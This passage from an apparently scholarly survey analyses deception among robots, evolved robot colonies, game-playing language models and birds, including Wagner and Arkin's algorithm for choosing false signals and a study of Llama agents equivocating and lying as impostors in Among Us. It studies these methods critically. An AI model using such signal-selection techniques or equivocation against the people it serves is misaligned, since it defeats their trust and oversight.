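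The compromise code is exactly halfway between the sender's best result and the receiver's. The sender can use one signal for each act, and the receiver then performs that act. Of the signals for act 3, 70% are sent in state 1 and 30% in state 2. Sending this signal in state 2 lowers the probability of that state from 1/3 to 0.3 and earns the sender 10 instead of 2. The signal is then deceptive by Skyrms's definition and misleading by the Brier score and the other accuracy measures that Fallis and Lewis consider. Yet it belongs to a code that Martínez chose for its fairness to both sides.

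Martínez objects to describing such cases as manipulation but does not reject Skyrms's definition. In another equilibrium of the game, the receiver gets its best result because it never chooses act 3. Martínez argues that if the sender manipulates the receiver at the first equilibrium, the receiver manipulates the sender at this one.

The argument shows that a deceptive signal can be part of an arrangement that benefits both parties, but not that such an arrangement would last. The compromise code is not an equilibrium, because in state 2 the sender would always do better by sending the signal for act 3. A common designer could make robots keep to the code, but self-interested agents would have a reason to break it.

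The same payoffs are possible without deception. The sender could always report the true state, and the receiver could choose act 3 in 70% of state-1 cases and 30% of state-2 cases. So we can't tell from the payoffs alone whether deception occurred.

### Gains and losses outside the pair

All these schemes focus on two parties, but others may gain or lose more. In Erat and Gneezy's experiment, when a Pareto white lie succeeded, the experimenters had to pay out $60 instead of $40. In the invented fire-ant case, the queen dies although she is neither the deceiver nor the mark.

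Benefits to third parties can also explain deception that seems to benefit nobody. Suppose a robot spends an hour at an empty loading bay to lure a rival there, while its teammates unload at the full one. The robot and its rival both lose time, so this counts as spiteful in the grid. If the whole team counts as the deceiver, the deception is selfish. Kin selection works similarly, with relatives in place of teammates. Without some benefit to third parties, it is hard to see why selection or a designer would maintain spiteful deception.

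As with the physiotherapy robot, the classification depends on counting the robot's payoff separately from its owner's. If the owner awarded the decoy a point for every minute the rival wasted, the decoy's deception would be selfish instead of spiteful.

The mark's owner may also have interests that differ from the mark's. A false report that a road is closed might save a delivery robot's battery by sparing it a steep climb, but delay its owner's parcels. A security robot that leaves its post because of a false alarm uses only a little charge, but its owner may lose everything the robot was guarding.

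## Robots built to deceive other robots for their own gain

Most of the real examples in class N-S-B, where a robot's behaviour misleads a machine or an animal for the robot's own benefit, come from Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The US Navy funded much of the early work, and the robots have military tasks: hiding from an enemy, guarding supplies or leading hostile robots to the wrong place. The main systems date from 2009 to about 2020. People wrote the rules these robots use to deceive, so what the deceiver stands to gain is fairly clear, though what the mark loses is often less clear.

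### When deception is worth trying

An *outcome matrix* lists what each of two agents gains or loses for every combination of their actions. Suppose a robot hides in one of two corridors and a seeker has time to search only one. The seeker gets 10 for finding the robot and −10 for missing it, and the robot gets the reverse.

| | Robot hides left | Robot hides right |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeker searches left** | Robot −10, seeker 10 | Robot 10, seeker −10 |
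| **Seeker searches right** | Robot 10, seeker −10 | Robot −10, seeker 10 |

In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin use two properties of such a matrix to decide whether a robot should deceive. They first published this part of their algorithm in 2009 and added a method for choosing a false signal in 2011.

The first property is *interdependence*, which is how much an agent's payoff depends on what the other does. A robot hiding on the left gets −10 or 10 depending on where the seeker looks, so it has a lot to gain by influencing the search. It would have no reason to mislead the seeker if its payoff were the same either way. The second property is *correspondence*, which is how much the two agents' payoffs rise and fall together. The payoffs in hide-and-seek are exact opposites, while those of teammates usually rise together, so a true signal would serve both teammates.

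The robot should deceive only if interdependence is above one threshold and correspondence is below another. Designers choose the thresholds to suit the application. Wagner and Arkin set them at 0.49 and −0.33 and tried the algorithm on five standard situations from game theory and social psychology.

| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: both do best by working together | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
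| Competitive: one side's gain is the other's loss | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust: cooperation is best for both, unless one doubts the other | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma: each does best by not cooperating while the other cooperates | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken: each chooses between a safe action and a risky one with extreme payoffs | 1.0 | 0.2 | Borderline |

These answers roughly match common sense, which is what Wagner and Arkin wanted to check, but they are sensitive to the thresholds. The competitive situation is the most obvious case for deception, yet it passes the first test by only 0.01. Chicken has the same two scores as the trust situation, so the algorithm should return "no" for both. Wagner and Arkin call chicken borderline because the answer would change if the risky action had a much higher payoff than the safe one. They accept that only psychological experiments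 could show whether people choose to deceive in the same situations.

They also gave two simulated agents 1,000 outcome matrices filled with random numbers. In the 191 that passed both tests, the deceiver replaced the mark's matrix with a false one, which the mark used to choose its action. The deceiver's average payoff was significantly higher than without deception (p < 0.01), whether the mark believed the false matrix every time or only 80% of the time.

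Wagner and Arkin concede that this result may look trivial, since their definition of deception already includes a benefit to the deceiver. They wanted to know how large the benefit was and whether it persisted despite some failures. The simulation doesn't show that a robot could make anyone believe a false matrix, because the program gave the mark that matrix directly. The matrices also included the marks' payoffs, but the published results give only the deceiver's, so we don't know how much the marks lost or whether all of them did.

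### Choosing a false signal

Once a robot has established that deception is worthwhile, it still has to work out what to do. Wagner and Arkin's algorithm takes four steps:

1. The robot finds the action by the mark that would hurt it most. If it is going to hide on the left, this is a search of the left corridor.
2. It works out the matrix that it would like the mark to believe, called the *induced matrix*. To do this, it subtracts a constant from the mark's payoff for the harmful action and adds a constant to the payoffs for all the others.
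3. For each false signal it could send, it predicts how the mark's expectations would change.
4. It sends the signal whose predicted effect is closest to the induced matrix, then carries out its real action.

If both constants are 20, the second step works like this for a robot that is going to hide on the left:

| Mark's action | Mark's true payoff | Change | Payoff the mark should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
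| Search left | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Search right | −10 | +20 | 10 |

A mark that believed the last column would search on the right. The robot would then get 10 instead of −10.

Predicting the effect of a signal is the hardest step and requires a model of the mark. In Wagner and Arkin's simulation, the hider could choose among three corridors and leave a false heat source, sound or set of tracks in any of them. The hider's model of the mark is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. A robot's position causes its heat, noise and tracks, so the mark can infer the position from these clues.

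If all three clues are in the right-hand corridor, the model gives a probability of 0.931 that the mark will search there and 0.0345 for each of the other corridors. The same figures follow if the corridors are initially equally likely and each clue triples the odds of one corridor relative to each of the others. Three clues then favor the right-hand corridor over each alternative by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, which gives it a probability of 27/29, or about 0.931. A single clue would give 3/5.

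The robot multiplies the mark's payoffs by these probabilities and compares the result with the induced matrix. Wagner and Arkin first compared the matrices cell by cell, but switched to comparing the average payoff of each of the mark's actions because a difference between two matrices matters only if it changes what the mark does.

The model assumes that the mark believes the false tracks. A mark that suspected a trick might ignore them, and a robot that foresaw this might leave tracks to its real hiding place. Wagner and Arkin recognise that this reasoning can go on for ever. Their algorithm stops at the first step, and in their tests neither side could learn from earlier games.

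Wagner and Arkin were mainly interested in how much the deceiver needs to know about its target. Tracks can't mislead a seeker that can't see, and coloured camouflage doesn't work against a robot that relies on infrared. They therefore simulated eight types of seeker, with every combination of infrared, hearing and vision, and let the hider ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, which the seeker always answered truthfully. The hider escaped 78% of the time with no questions and 95% of the time with all three. They report 30 runs for each number of questions and margins of error of three to five percentage points. Those margins are too narrow for 30 single games, so each run presumably included several.

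A seeker with no sensors missed the hider about 66% of the time, as it would by searching at random. Seekers with one sensor missed it significantly more often, so having a sensor made them easier to deceive. Seekers with two sensors did not differ significantly from seekers with one.

### Twenty games of hide-and-seek

Wagner and Arkin also tested the method on two small wheeled robots with webcams. There were three hiding places, and on the way to them stood a blue, a red and a green marker that a passing robot could knock over. The hider first drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers fell. The seeker did the same separately, with these results:

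| Destination | Blue fell | Red fell | Green fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Centre | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Suppose the seeker finds the red marker down and the other two standing. According to its records, the probability of this pattern is 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.03 if the hider went left, 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if it went to the centre, and 0 if it went right. If all three places were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the hider is in the centre is now 0.45/0.48, or about 0.94, so the seeker goes there. The hider's records were somewhat different, but they also made the centre the most likely place. To hide on the left or right, the hider could therefore drive towards the centre, knock over the red marker and then turn off to its real hiding place.

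The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. In all five failures, the hider had left the wrong pattern of markers. In two of them, it tried to knock over the red marker and missed all three markers. When every marker is standing, the seeker's records give a probability of about 0.53 that the hider is in the right-hand place, so the hider was presumably there. In the other three failures, it accidentally knocked over a marker that revealed its real position. It also left the wrong pattern in two further trials, but the seeker happened to go to the wrong place anyway.

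A 75% success rate is weak evidence that the deception worked, because a seeker searching at random would miss the hider two times in three, and would fail in at least 15 of 20 trials about 30% of the time. The 13 trials in which the markers fell as planned are better evidence. The seeker went to the wrong place in all of them, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 times. So the false signals seem to have worked when the robot managed to produce them, and the weak point was its driving.

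Wagner and Arkin deliberately left out a control algorithm. They argue that in a new field with no established standards, doing better than a control might only show that the control was weak. Random search would still have been a useful comparison.

Wagner and Arkin measured where the seeker looked but assumed how much it lost, assigning a failed search a value of −10, which they describe as arbitrary. A wasted trip uses some time and battery charge, but they did not record either.

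### Guarding food by visiting empty stores

Tree squirrels bury food in many places and patrol these sites. Biologists reported in 2008 that when a potential thief is near, the squirrels visit several empty sites instead. In *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (2012), Shim and Arkin turned this observation into rules for a simulated robot that guards its stores against a competitor.

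When no competitor is around, the robot moves between its stores and visits the fuller ones more often. The probability that it goes from store *i* to store *j* is

P(*i* → *j*) = *n*ⱼ / Σ *n*ₖ, summed over every store *k* except *i*,

where *n* is the number of items in a store. If three stores hold 10, 1 and 1 items, a robot leaving one of the nearly empty stores goes to the full one with a probability of 10/11. It then waits there for one second per item. An observer can therefore learn from its movements both where the food is and roughly how much there is.

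The competitor wanders around until it sees the guard, then measures how long the guard stays in one place. If the guard stays longer than a set threshold, the competitor goes there to steal. To prevent theft, the guard switches to visiting empty places as soon as it detects the competitor. It chooses among them with equal probability, because Shim and Arkin had no data on how squirrels choose.

They ran the simulation 30 times with this trick and 30 times without it. The deception did not prevent the theft, but the competitor took about a third longer to find and start robbing a real store, averaging 10.4 minutes instead of 7.69 (p = 0.0009).

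The comparison doesn't show whether the false visits made the difference. Without deception, the guard kept visiting the real stores while the competitor watched. A guard that stopped patrolling would also have avoided revealing them and might have done just as well. In Bell and Whaley's terms, the deceptive robot both hid the true and showed the false, and Shim and Arkin did not test the two separately.

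*Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, an August 2014 report by Shim and Arkin, repeats the simulation results and adds a test on two real robots, with two blue baskets as the real stores and three yellow cones as the empty ones. Shim and Arkin first steered the competitor by remote control to check that the guard changed its route. They then let the competitor act on its own and counted how often it found a real store within a time limit, with five runs for each limit.

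| Minutes allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts with deception, out of 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Thefts without deception, out of 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two conditions differ only at three and four minutes. Even the larger difference, two thefts against five, could easily be due to chance with so few runs (p is about 0.17 on Fisher's exact test). Shim and Arkin fitted a curve to each row and concluded that the robbery rate rises more slowly with deception, but both curves are based on the same few runs. The experiment does show that switching routes works on real machines. The evidence that it protects the stores comes mainly from the simulation.

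In this case the experimenters did measure a loss to the deceived competitor, as a delay, but they did not count the energy it wasted or the food it eventually got. The competitor is also easy to deceive because its rules don't let it remember which places were empty. When it reaches a place and finds no food, it just goes back to wandering. A competitor with even a short memory would probably recognize the trick after a few visits.

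### Bluffing in a mob

Some birds gather around a predator and harass it until it gives up. A weak bird that joins in is bluffing, because it adds to the apparent strength of the mob but would be easy to catch if the predator attacked. Arkin's *Robots that Need to Mislead* summarises simulations of this bluffing that he and Justin Davis published in 2012.

The model draws on the handicap principle, originally the idea that animal signals must be honest if they burden the sender enough. In 1993, the biologists Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen argued that some bluffing can persist without destroying the signalling system. Davis and Arkin wanted to find out when bluffing is beneficial. In their model, harassment frustrates the predator, and a mob above a certain size makes it flee.

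Bluffing was the best strategy when the weak birds brought the mob up to that minimum size, because the predator then fled without attacking. In smaller mobs, the predator attacked and bluffers suffered heavily, so mortality was lowest when all the birds were honest. When Davis and Arkin reduced the penalty for bluffing, some deception could lower mortality even when the predator attacked.

Suppose a predator flees only from a mob of at least six birds. Five strong birds can't drive it off alone, but if one weak bird joins them, all six survive. If there are only three strong birds, the weak one makes four and endangers itself for nothing. It should therefore join only if it can tell how many others are there. A successful bluff benefits the whole mob. The deception is still self-oriented because the bluffer gains too, but most of the gain may go to birds that deceived nobody.

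Davis and Arkin's results concern the birds' mortality. The predator's loss is an assumption, though it is plausible that a predator loses a meal when a bluff makes it leave. When Arkin summarized the work, the model had run only in simulation, and the laboratory was starting to transfer it to robots.

### Leading a team astray

Robots in teams often respond to what their teammates do, and an opponent can exploit this. *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, by Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan, describes simulations from about 2020 that tested whether a leader could draw a group of robots away with the help of *shills*, accomplices that look just like the other members of the group.

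The marks in these simulations use a *flocking threshold* to decide when to join other robots. Each mark estimates the speed of the robots around it by comparing their current positions with those ten steps earlier, and counts the ones moving fast enough as "moving with intent". The mark joins the fast-moving robots when this count reaches its threshold, and goes back to wandering when the count drops below it. The idea comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who proposed that people join a crowd's action once they have seen enough others take it.

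Only the leader knows the destination, which is 200 metres away. The shills wander among the marks until the leader sets off and signals to them. They then follow the leader and any other robots moving with intent. A mark that sees the leader and two shills moving appears to have three independent signs that something is worth following, because it cannot tell that the three are working together.

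The most informative condition had 12 marks: one with a threshold of 1, two at each threshold from 2 to 6, and one with a threshold of 7. If every robot could see every other, the leader would need no help. It would set off the mark with a threshold of 1, and together they would set off the two marks with a threshold of 2. Those four moving robots would set off the four marks with thresholds of 3 and 4, and the resulting eight would set off the rest.

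In the simulation, however, the leader alone usually got no marks to move, probably because marks count only the robots they can see within a certain distance, and the leader may be out of range before the chain starts. With two shills, three robots set off at once, which is enough to move five of the marks. Those eight robots are then enough to move the others. The medians below are the share of marks that reached the destination, from ten runs in each condition.

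| | No shills | One shill | Two shills |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 0 | 0.417 | 1.0 |
| Large obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no obstacle, the three conditions differed significantly (p < 0.001). One shill typically led away five of the 12 marks, and two shills led away nearly all of them.

The obstacle between the start and the destination was 20 metres across. It often hid the leader from the shills, and the whole group then got stuck behind it while the leader drove on. The medians don't show how much the runs varied. With one or two shills, the standard deviation was 0.478, so most of the marks must have got through in a few runs. Pettinati and colleagues suggest that shills could be told the destination or programmed to keep the leader in view, but any extra behaviour would make them easier to distinguish from the marks.

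The shills helped only under particular conditions. Each robot moves according to a weighted sum of attractions and repulsions, and the result depends on the weight given to the shills' attraction to the flock. When this weight was high, the shills made no significant difference, and the median share stayed below a quarter. As the flock approached the leader, the shills' attraction to the flock seems to have cancelled their attraction to the leader, so the group often stopped just short of the destination.

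Shills were also unnecessary when every mark had a threshold of 1 or 2. With no obstacle, the leader alone led away all 12 marks in the median run. With a small obstacle, adding two shills lowered the median fraction of marks led away from 0.958 to 0.583, although the difference was not significant.

Pettinati and colleagues measured how many marks moved and assumed that moving was bad for them. The destination is supposed to give the deceiving team an advantage, but nothing happens to the marks when they arrive. If the destination had been a charging station, the robots could have moved in exactly the same way, and the deception would have benefited the marks. The deception therefore counts as self-oriented only because of how the paper describes the destination.

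The team did the work partly to help develop defences against such tricks. A higher threshold is the obvious defence, but it would also make robots slower to follow a teammate that had found something important.

### Deception during a chase

Unlike the targets in most of these systems, the robots in *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) take into account that others may be deceiving them. The paper models a game with any number of robots and a fixed number of stages. Each robot has private information, called its *type*. The other robots know which types are possible and that a robot may try to hide its own, but they never learn its type for certain.

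In one version, an evader tries to reach one of several targets without being caught. The evader's type is the target it has chosen. The pursuer knows the possible targets and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each as it watches the evader move. The new probability of a target is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely the observed movement would be if the evader had chosen that target.

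Suppose the pursuer thinks two targets, north and south, are equally likely. If a certain move is twice as likely from an evader heading north as from one heading south, seeing the move once raises the probability of north from 1/2 to 2/3, and seeing it again raises the probability to 4/5. The evader can keep the pursuer uncertain by taking a less direct route, but this may take more time or energy. The pursuer can't wait until it is sure, because by then the evader may have arrived.

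Each robot tries to minimise its own expected cost over the remaining stages. Huang and Zhu look for an equilibrium, in which no robot could do better by changing only its own strategy. They solve the game for a standard class of problems in which the robots' movements follow linear equations and their costs are quadratic.

Huang and Zhu treat deception between robots as having drawbacks as well as benefits, and define a *price of deception* for assessing it and designing the robots' strategies. They also define *deceivability*, which concerns the limits of what deception can achieve and depends on how easily others can tell one type from another. In their case study of pursuit, they record when the truth comes out and how far apart the robots are at the end.

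In Huang and Zhu's model, each robot has its own cost function, so the deceived robot's loss can be calculated rather than assumed. The loss is still not observed, because the modellers chose the cost functions and got their results from numerical experiments. The deceived robot's loss also need not equal the deceiver's gain. Huang and Zhu found that in some cases both sides did better when the pursuer learned from what it saw.

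The pursuer can also deceive, because the evader doesn't know how manoeuvrable the pursuer is. In the case study, a pursuer with low manoeuvrability could benefit from pretending to be more agile, but an agile pursuer did not benefit from pretending to be less agile.

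## Deception that nobody programmed

The designers of the robots in Arkin's laboratory decided in advance what each deceiver stood to gain. Misleading signals can also arise without that decision, when robots inherit their controllers from the earlier robots that did best at a task. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, bred robots this way, and in one of their four conditions the robots came to mislead one another about where to find food. Because no engineer chose who would benefit from these signals, we have to work it out from which signals spread and which robots did better or worse because of them.

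### Breeding robots that can signal

Ten robots started at random positions in a square arena three metres wide, with a food source towards one corner and a poison source towards the opposite one. Both sources gave off red light that the robots could see from anywhere. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent on the food's disc and lost a point for every twentieth of a second on the poison's. Each robot also had a ring that could shine blue light, which the other robots could see. There was no penalty for shining it.

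At most eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away. A robot that emitted light at the food would help others find it and might then lose its own place.

A neural network with 30 connections used each robot's sensor readings to set the speed of its two tracks and switch its blue light on or off. The robot's "genome" was a list of the connections' strengths. These strengths were random at first, so the robots could not steer towards food and the light conveyed no information.

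In every generation, Floreano and colleagues selected 200 of the 1,000 robots as parents, then recombined and mutated their genomes to form 100 new colonies. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. Under individual selection, the robots with the highest scores became parents, while under colony selection every robot in the best 20 colonies did, including any that had scored badly. The researchers ran each condition 20 times, for 500 generations each time. The breeding took place in a physics-based simulator, but the evolved controllers produced the same behaviour in real robots.

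The table compares the results with those of control colonies whose blue lights didn't work.

| | Selection on individuals | Selection on colonies |
|---|---|---|
| **Clones** | Useful signals, better foraging | Useful signals, better foraging |
| **Unrelated robots** | Misleading signals, worse foraging | Useful signals, better foraging |

Mitri (2009) puts the three improvements at between 7.1% and 16.7%, and the loss at 4.7%, in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, a doctoral thesis on the same system.

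The useful signals took two forms. Among clones under colony selection, the robots shone mainly near the food in 12 of the 20 runs and mainly near the poison in the other eight. They approached blue light in all 12 runs where it marked food and avoided it in seven of the eight where it marked poison. Shining near the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197, yet no run switched from one code to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have ruined the communication.

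### Feeding in the dark

In all 20 runs, unrelated robots under individual selection tended to emit blue light when they were far from the food. In 17 of those runs, the robots tended to approach blue light, although one would expect robots that evolved among such signals to avoid it.

Floreano and colleagues suspected that the attraction to blue light dated from the early generations, when robots emitted it at random. Robots that had found the food stayed there, so there was more blue light around it, and approaching the light was a good way to find food. At that stage the light was a cue, because it had not evolved to inform other robots.

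Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this explanation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They first bred robots that had to shine at random half the time. From the third generation on, blue light was brighter near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth generation the robots were significantly attracted to the light.

They then let the robots' use of the light evolve and measured how much it revealed. They divided each robot's view into four quadrants, ranked these by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quadrant, the next brightest and so on. From the entropy *H* of these four proportions they calculated an index of information:

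*I* = (*H*max − *H*) / *H*max

*H*max is the entropy when the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant. The index is 0 if the light gives no information about the food's direction and 1 if it identifies the direction perfectly. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, the value it would have if the food lay in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

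By then, robots were crowding around the food, and selection favoured those that stayed dark while they fed. The index fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to shine near the food than near the poison.

The robots never completely concealed the food's location. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never emitted light near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. As the light became a less reliable sign of food, other robots followed it less, so a robot that emitted light near the food lost less. Mutation kept producing such robots, and selection hardly removed them.

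To test the role of mutation, the researchers made it 100 times rarer from generation 250. The robots then shone their lights near the food a third less often, but the light revealed the food's location as much as before. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots reached the food, which made up for each one shining less often.

### Deceptive or merely secretive?

The 2007 paper calls the unrelated robots' strategy deceptive, but Mitri concludes in the thesis that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" and instead concealed information. In Bell and Whaley's terms, the two accounts differ on whether selection favoured showing the false or only hiding the true.

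The later experiment is better evidence for hiding. The robots at first shone half the time wherever they were, and the rate then fell most near the food. They may have kept shining over empty floor because it did them no harm. The light there could also have helped them by drawing rivals away from the food, as Floreano and colleagues proposed, but neither experiment separated this effect from the advantage of feeding in the dark.

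A robot approaches a light over empty floor because approaching lights led earlier robots to food. Under Birch's definition, the shining robot deceives it only if selection has maintained the shining partly because other robots approach it. If the shining is just left over from earlier generations, the approaching robot is misinformed in Skyrms's sense but not deceived. Staying dark at the food is closer to Artiga and Paternotte's earlier definition, which includes keeping a receiver from learning something. Their later definition, which requires a false representation, would probably exclude it.

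### Gains and losses without a designer

Every robot in these colonies both sends and receives signals, and the performance figures are averages over many robots, so they don't measure what one robot gained by deceiving another. We have to infer that gain from selection. Mitri and colleagues estimated how strongly selection favoured emitting less light near the food in each generation. This selection tended to be stronger when the robots were more attracted to blue light, as one would expect if staying dark helped a robot by keeping rivals away. The correlation was weak, averaging 0.13, and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

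The receivers' loss depends on the baseline. Mitri calls a signal deceptive if receivers do worse than if they had not perceived it, and unreliable if they do worse than they would with a random signal. By the first definition, the 4.7% loss compared with colonies without lights suggests deception.

Mitri traces the loss to 2.3% of the robots, which were either strongly attracted to blue light or strongly repelled by it. These robots scored 0.01 on average, while robots with the most successful response averaged 0.29. But if 2.3% of robots lose nearly their whole score, the overall average falls by only about 2%, so something else must account for at least half of the loss.

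The other 97.7% did not differ significantly from the best performers. They included robots that ignored the light, so a single robot had little to gain by ignoring it while the others carried on as before. However, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, also bred separate populations in which every robot could emit blue light but not see it. Unrelated robots that could see the light did significantly worse than these blind ones.

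### How relatives change the calculation

Unrelated robots hid the food, while clones advertised it at some cost to themselves. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule explains how such a costly signal can spread. As Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, state it, a behaviour becomes more common when

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the altruist, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness. In the light experiments, *r* is the probability that a receiver is the sender's clone.

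Suppose a robot that lights up at the food loses 10 points when others push it aside, and one other robot gains 30. Between clones, relatedness (*r*) is 1, so the net effect is 1 × 30 − 10 = 20 and the behaviour spreads. If *r* is 0.25, the net effect is 0.25 × 30 − 10 = −2.5 and the behaviour dies out.

The 2010 study varied relatedness across five levels from 0 to 1, using groups of eight robots and 30 runs at each level. As relatedness rose, the light became a more reliable guide to the food (correlation 0.58) and the robots foraged better (correlation 0.64). Among the blind robots, foraging did not improve significantly with relatedness, so the improvement seems to have come from the signals. Performance did not improve further between relatedness of 0.75 and 1.

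Robots have shown the same pattern in a task without light signals. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes experiments in which robots could push small tokens to a nest alone or large ones together. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which earned them the most individually, while related robots cooperated on the large tokens even though each earned less by doing so. Similarly, in the selection experiment on bacteria in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, lower relatedness led to a partial breakdown of chemical signalling.

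Hamilton's rule applies to false signals as well as true ones. A false signal that loses its sender 10 points and saves the receiver 30 could spread if relatedness were above one third. If it instead gained the sender 10 and lost the receiver 30, it could spread only if relatedness were below one third. Relatedness therefore affects which of the four combinations of gain and loss can spread by selection.

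The term "self-oriented" is also ambiguous when the robots are clones. A clone that gives up its place at the food loses points, but other robots with the same genome gain them.

Selecting robots by colony can also discourage deception, even when the robots are unrelated. A robot that misled its companions would raise its own score but lower the colony's, and only the colony's score determines whether that robot becomes a parent.

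The related robots did not evolve to deceive one another for the deceived robot's benefit, although this is mathematically possible. Such deception was useless in this arena because a robot that learned where the food was would go there without being deceived.

### Language models with secret roles

Software agents can also mislead one another without anyone writing their lies. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had language models (programs that generate text) play a text version of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing a set of tasks or voting out every impostor. The impostors kill crewmates and win once there are as many impostors as crewmates left. When somebody reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

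Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, a model that Meta released in 2024. Each received a secret role, an objective and the rules, but no script. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games with four to eight players, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors.

The researchers first had another language model, Gemini, sort 34,882 utterances from the players' meetings by speech act, meaning what the speaker is doing by saying something. *Directives* try to get others to act, as in "Let's all check Electrical next." *Representatives* assert that something is true, *commissives* promise something, and *expressives* convey a state of mind. A fifth type, *declarations*, never occurred. About 98% of the utterances were directives. Representatives, which include denials and alibis, made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said.

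Gemini also checked for three forms of deception. An impostor *falsifies* by claiming to have been in a room where it wasn't. It *conceals* by mentioning its finished tasks but not the killing nearby. It *equivocates* by giving a vague answer that is misleading but not strictly false. Of the utterances coded as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocations, 2.2% falsifications and 0.7% concealments, and the rest were missing or unclassifiable. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright falsehoods in such models but doesn't discourage vagueness, and may even reward it.

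These figures are uncertain. Gemini classified the speech acts three times and gave only 40.9% of utterances the same label each time, so a difference of about one percentage point between roles is hard to trust. The deception labels were more stable, with 87.2% identical across three runs, and Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50. But the coding table has no category for honest statements, and equivocation was also the most common label among crewmates, who had no comparable reason to deceive, so much of it may have been vague talk.

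### Whether deception won games

Impostors won more often than crewmates, and the more impostors there were, the larger their advantage. But none of the three forms of deception significantly predicted who won. Crews did better when they ejected more players, while the amount of talk made little difference.

Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (correlation 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to growing suspicion. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind. Equivocation and directives rose together, which fits either explanation.

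The results don't show that deception was useless to the impostors, because the experiment didn't compare their win rate with that of impostors required to answer truthfully. The experiment also used only one model, and Milkowski and Weninger acknowledge that others might behave differently.

The only payoff in this experiment is winning or losing. Under the rules, the crewmates lose whenever an impostor wins, but that doesn't show whether, or how much, a particular lie harmed the crewmate who believed it. Since the researchers logged every vote, one could check whether crewmates were more likely to vote against an innocent player after an evasive answer.

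Milkowski and Weninger also discuss a 2025 study of the same game by Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, which scores models with a "Deception Elo", named after the chess rating system. Milkowski and Weninger report that, in this study, models built for reasoning are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. The rating measures the deceiver's success, not how much each deceived player loses.

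### Assigned and discovered beneficiaries

An impostor's lie in *Among Us* is meant to help the impostors, so its aim is self-oriented even if it backfires and gets the speaker ejected. The intended beneficiary is therefore known before anyone speaks. Nobody could have named a beneficiary for the robots' blue light in the first generation. The light at first helped whichever robots followed it, and it became clear only in later generations that robots gained by withholding it.

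An agent's assigned role shows who should gain from its lies, but not why it speaks as it does. The players did not learn from one game to the next, so an evasive answer that saved an impostor did not become more likely in later games. If Milkowski and Weninger are right, the habit of hedging comes from safety training, and impostors and crewmates share it. Under a functional definition, such hedging would not be deceptive merely because it happened to help an impostor.

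A false alibi is easier to connect with the role, because the impostor has a killing to hide and may give the alibi to hide it. Showing this would require evidence of how the model chose its answer, since the answer wasn't shaped by selection within the game. Alternatively, researchers could let the models learn from wins and losses over many games. If impostors became more evasive and crewmates didn't, the impostor would be the beneficiary by selection as well as by role.

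## Animals deceived for their own good

Birch has found only one persuasive example of an animal that benefits from being deceived, in pied babblers, the ground-feeding birds that drongos rob in the Kalahari. All the adults in a babbler family group help feed the young, so an adult that misleads a young bird may be its parent or a helper.

### A food call without food

Adult babblers give a purring call when they bring food to the nest, and by 14 days old the nestlings have learned to beg when they hear it. Nestlings are more likely to beg if they have not eaten recently, which suggests that the call makes them expect food.

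The nestlings learn to respond to the purr call because it comes with food. In a 2008 experiment that Birch cites, researchers played recordings of the call at nests. Nestlings normally begin to respond at 13 days, but those that heard the recordings during feeding visits on days 9 to 11 were responding by day 11. Recordings played between feeding visits did not make nestlings respond early.

After the young leave the nest, and especially on the first day, adults also purr when they have no food to offer. They do this to lead fledglings from one feeding site to another, and in the minutes after an alarm call. The fledglings move towards the adult, and so away from the nest and the place where the predator appeared.

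Raihani and Ridley (2007), in *Adult vocalizations during provisioning*, played young babblers recordings of adults' purr calls, some given with food and some without. The young birds responded the same way to both, so Raihani and Ridley infer that they expected food in either case. They also report that fledglings benefited directly from approaching an adult that purred without food.

### Why fledglings respond

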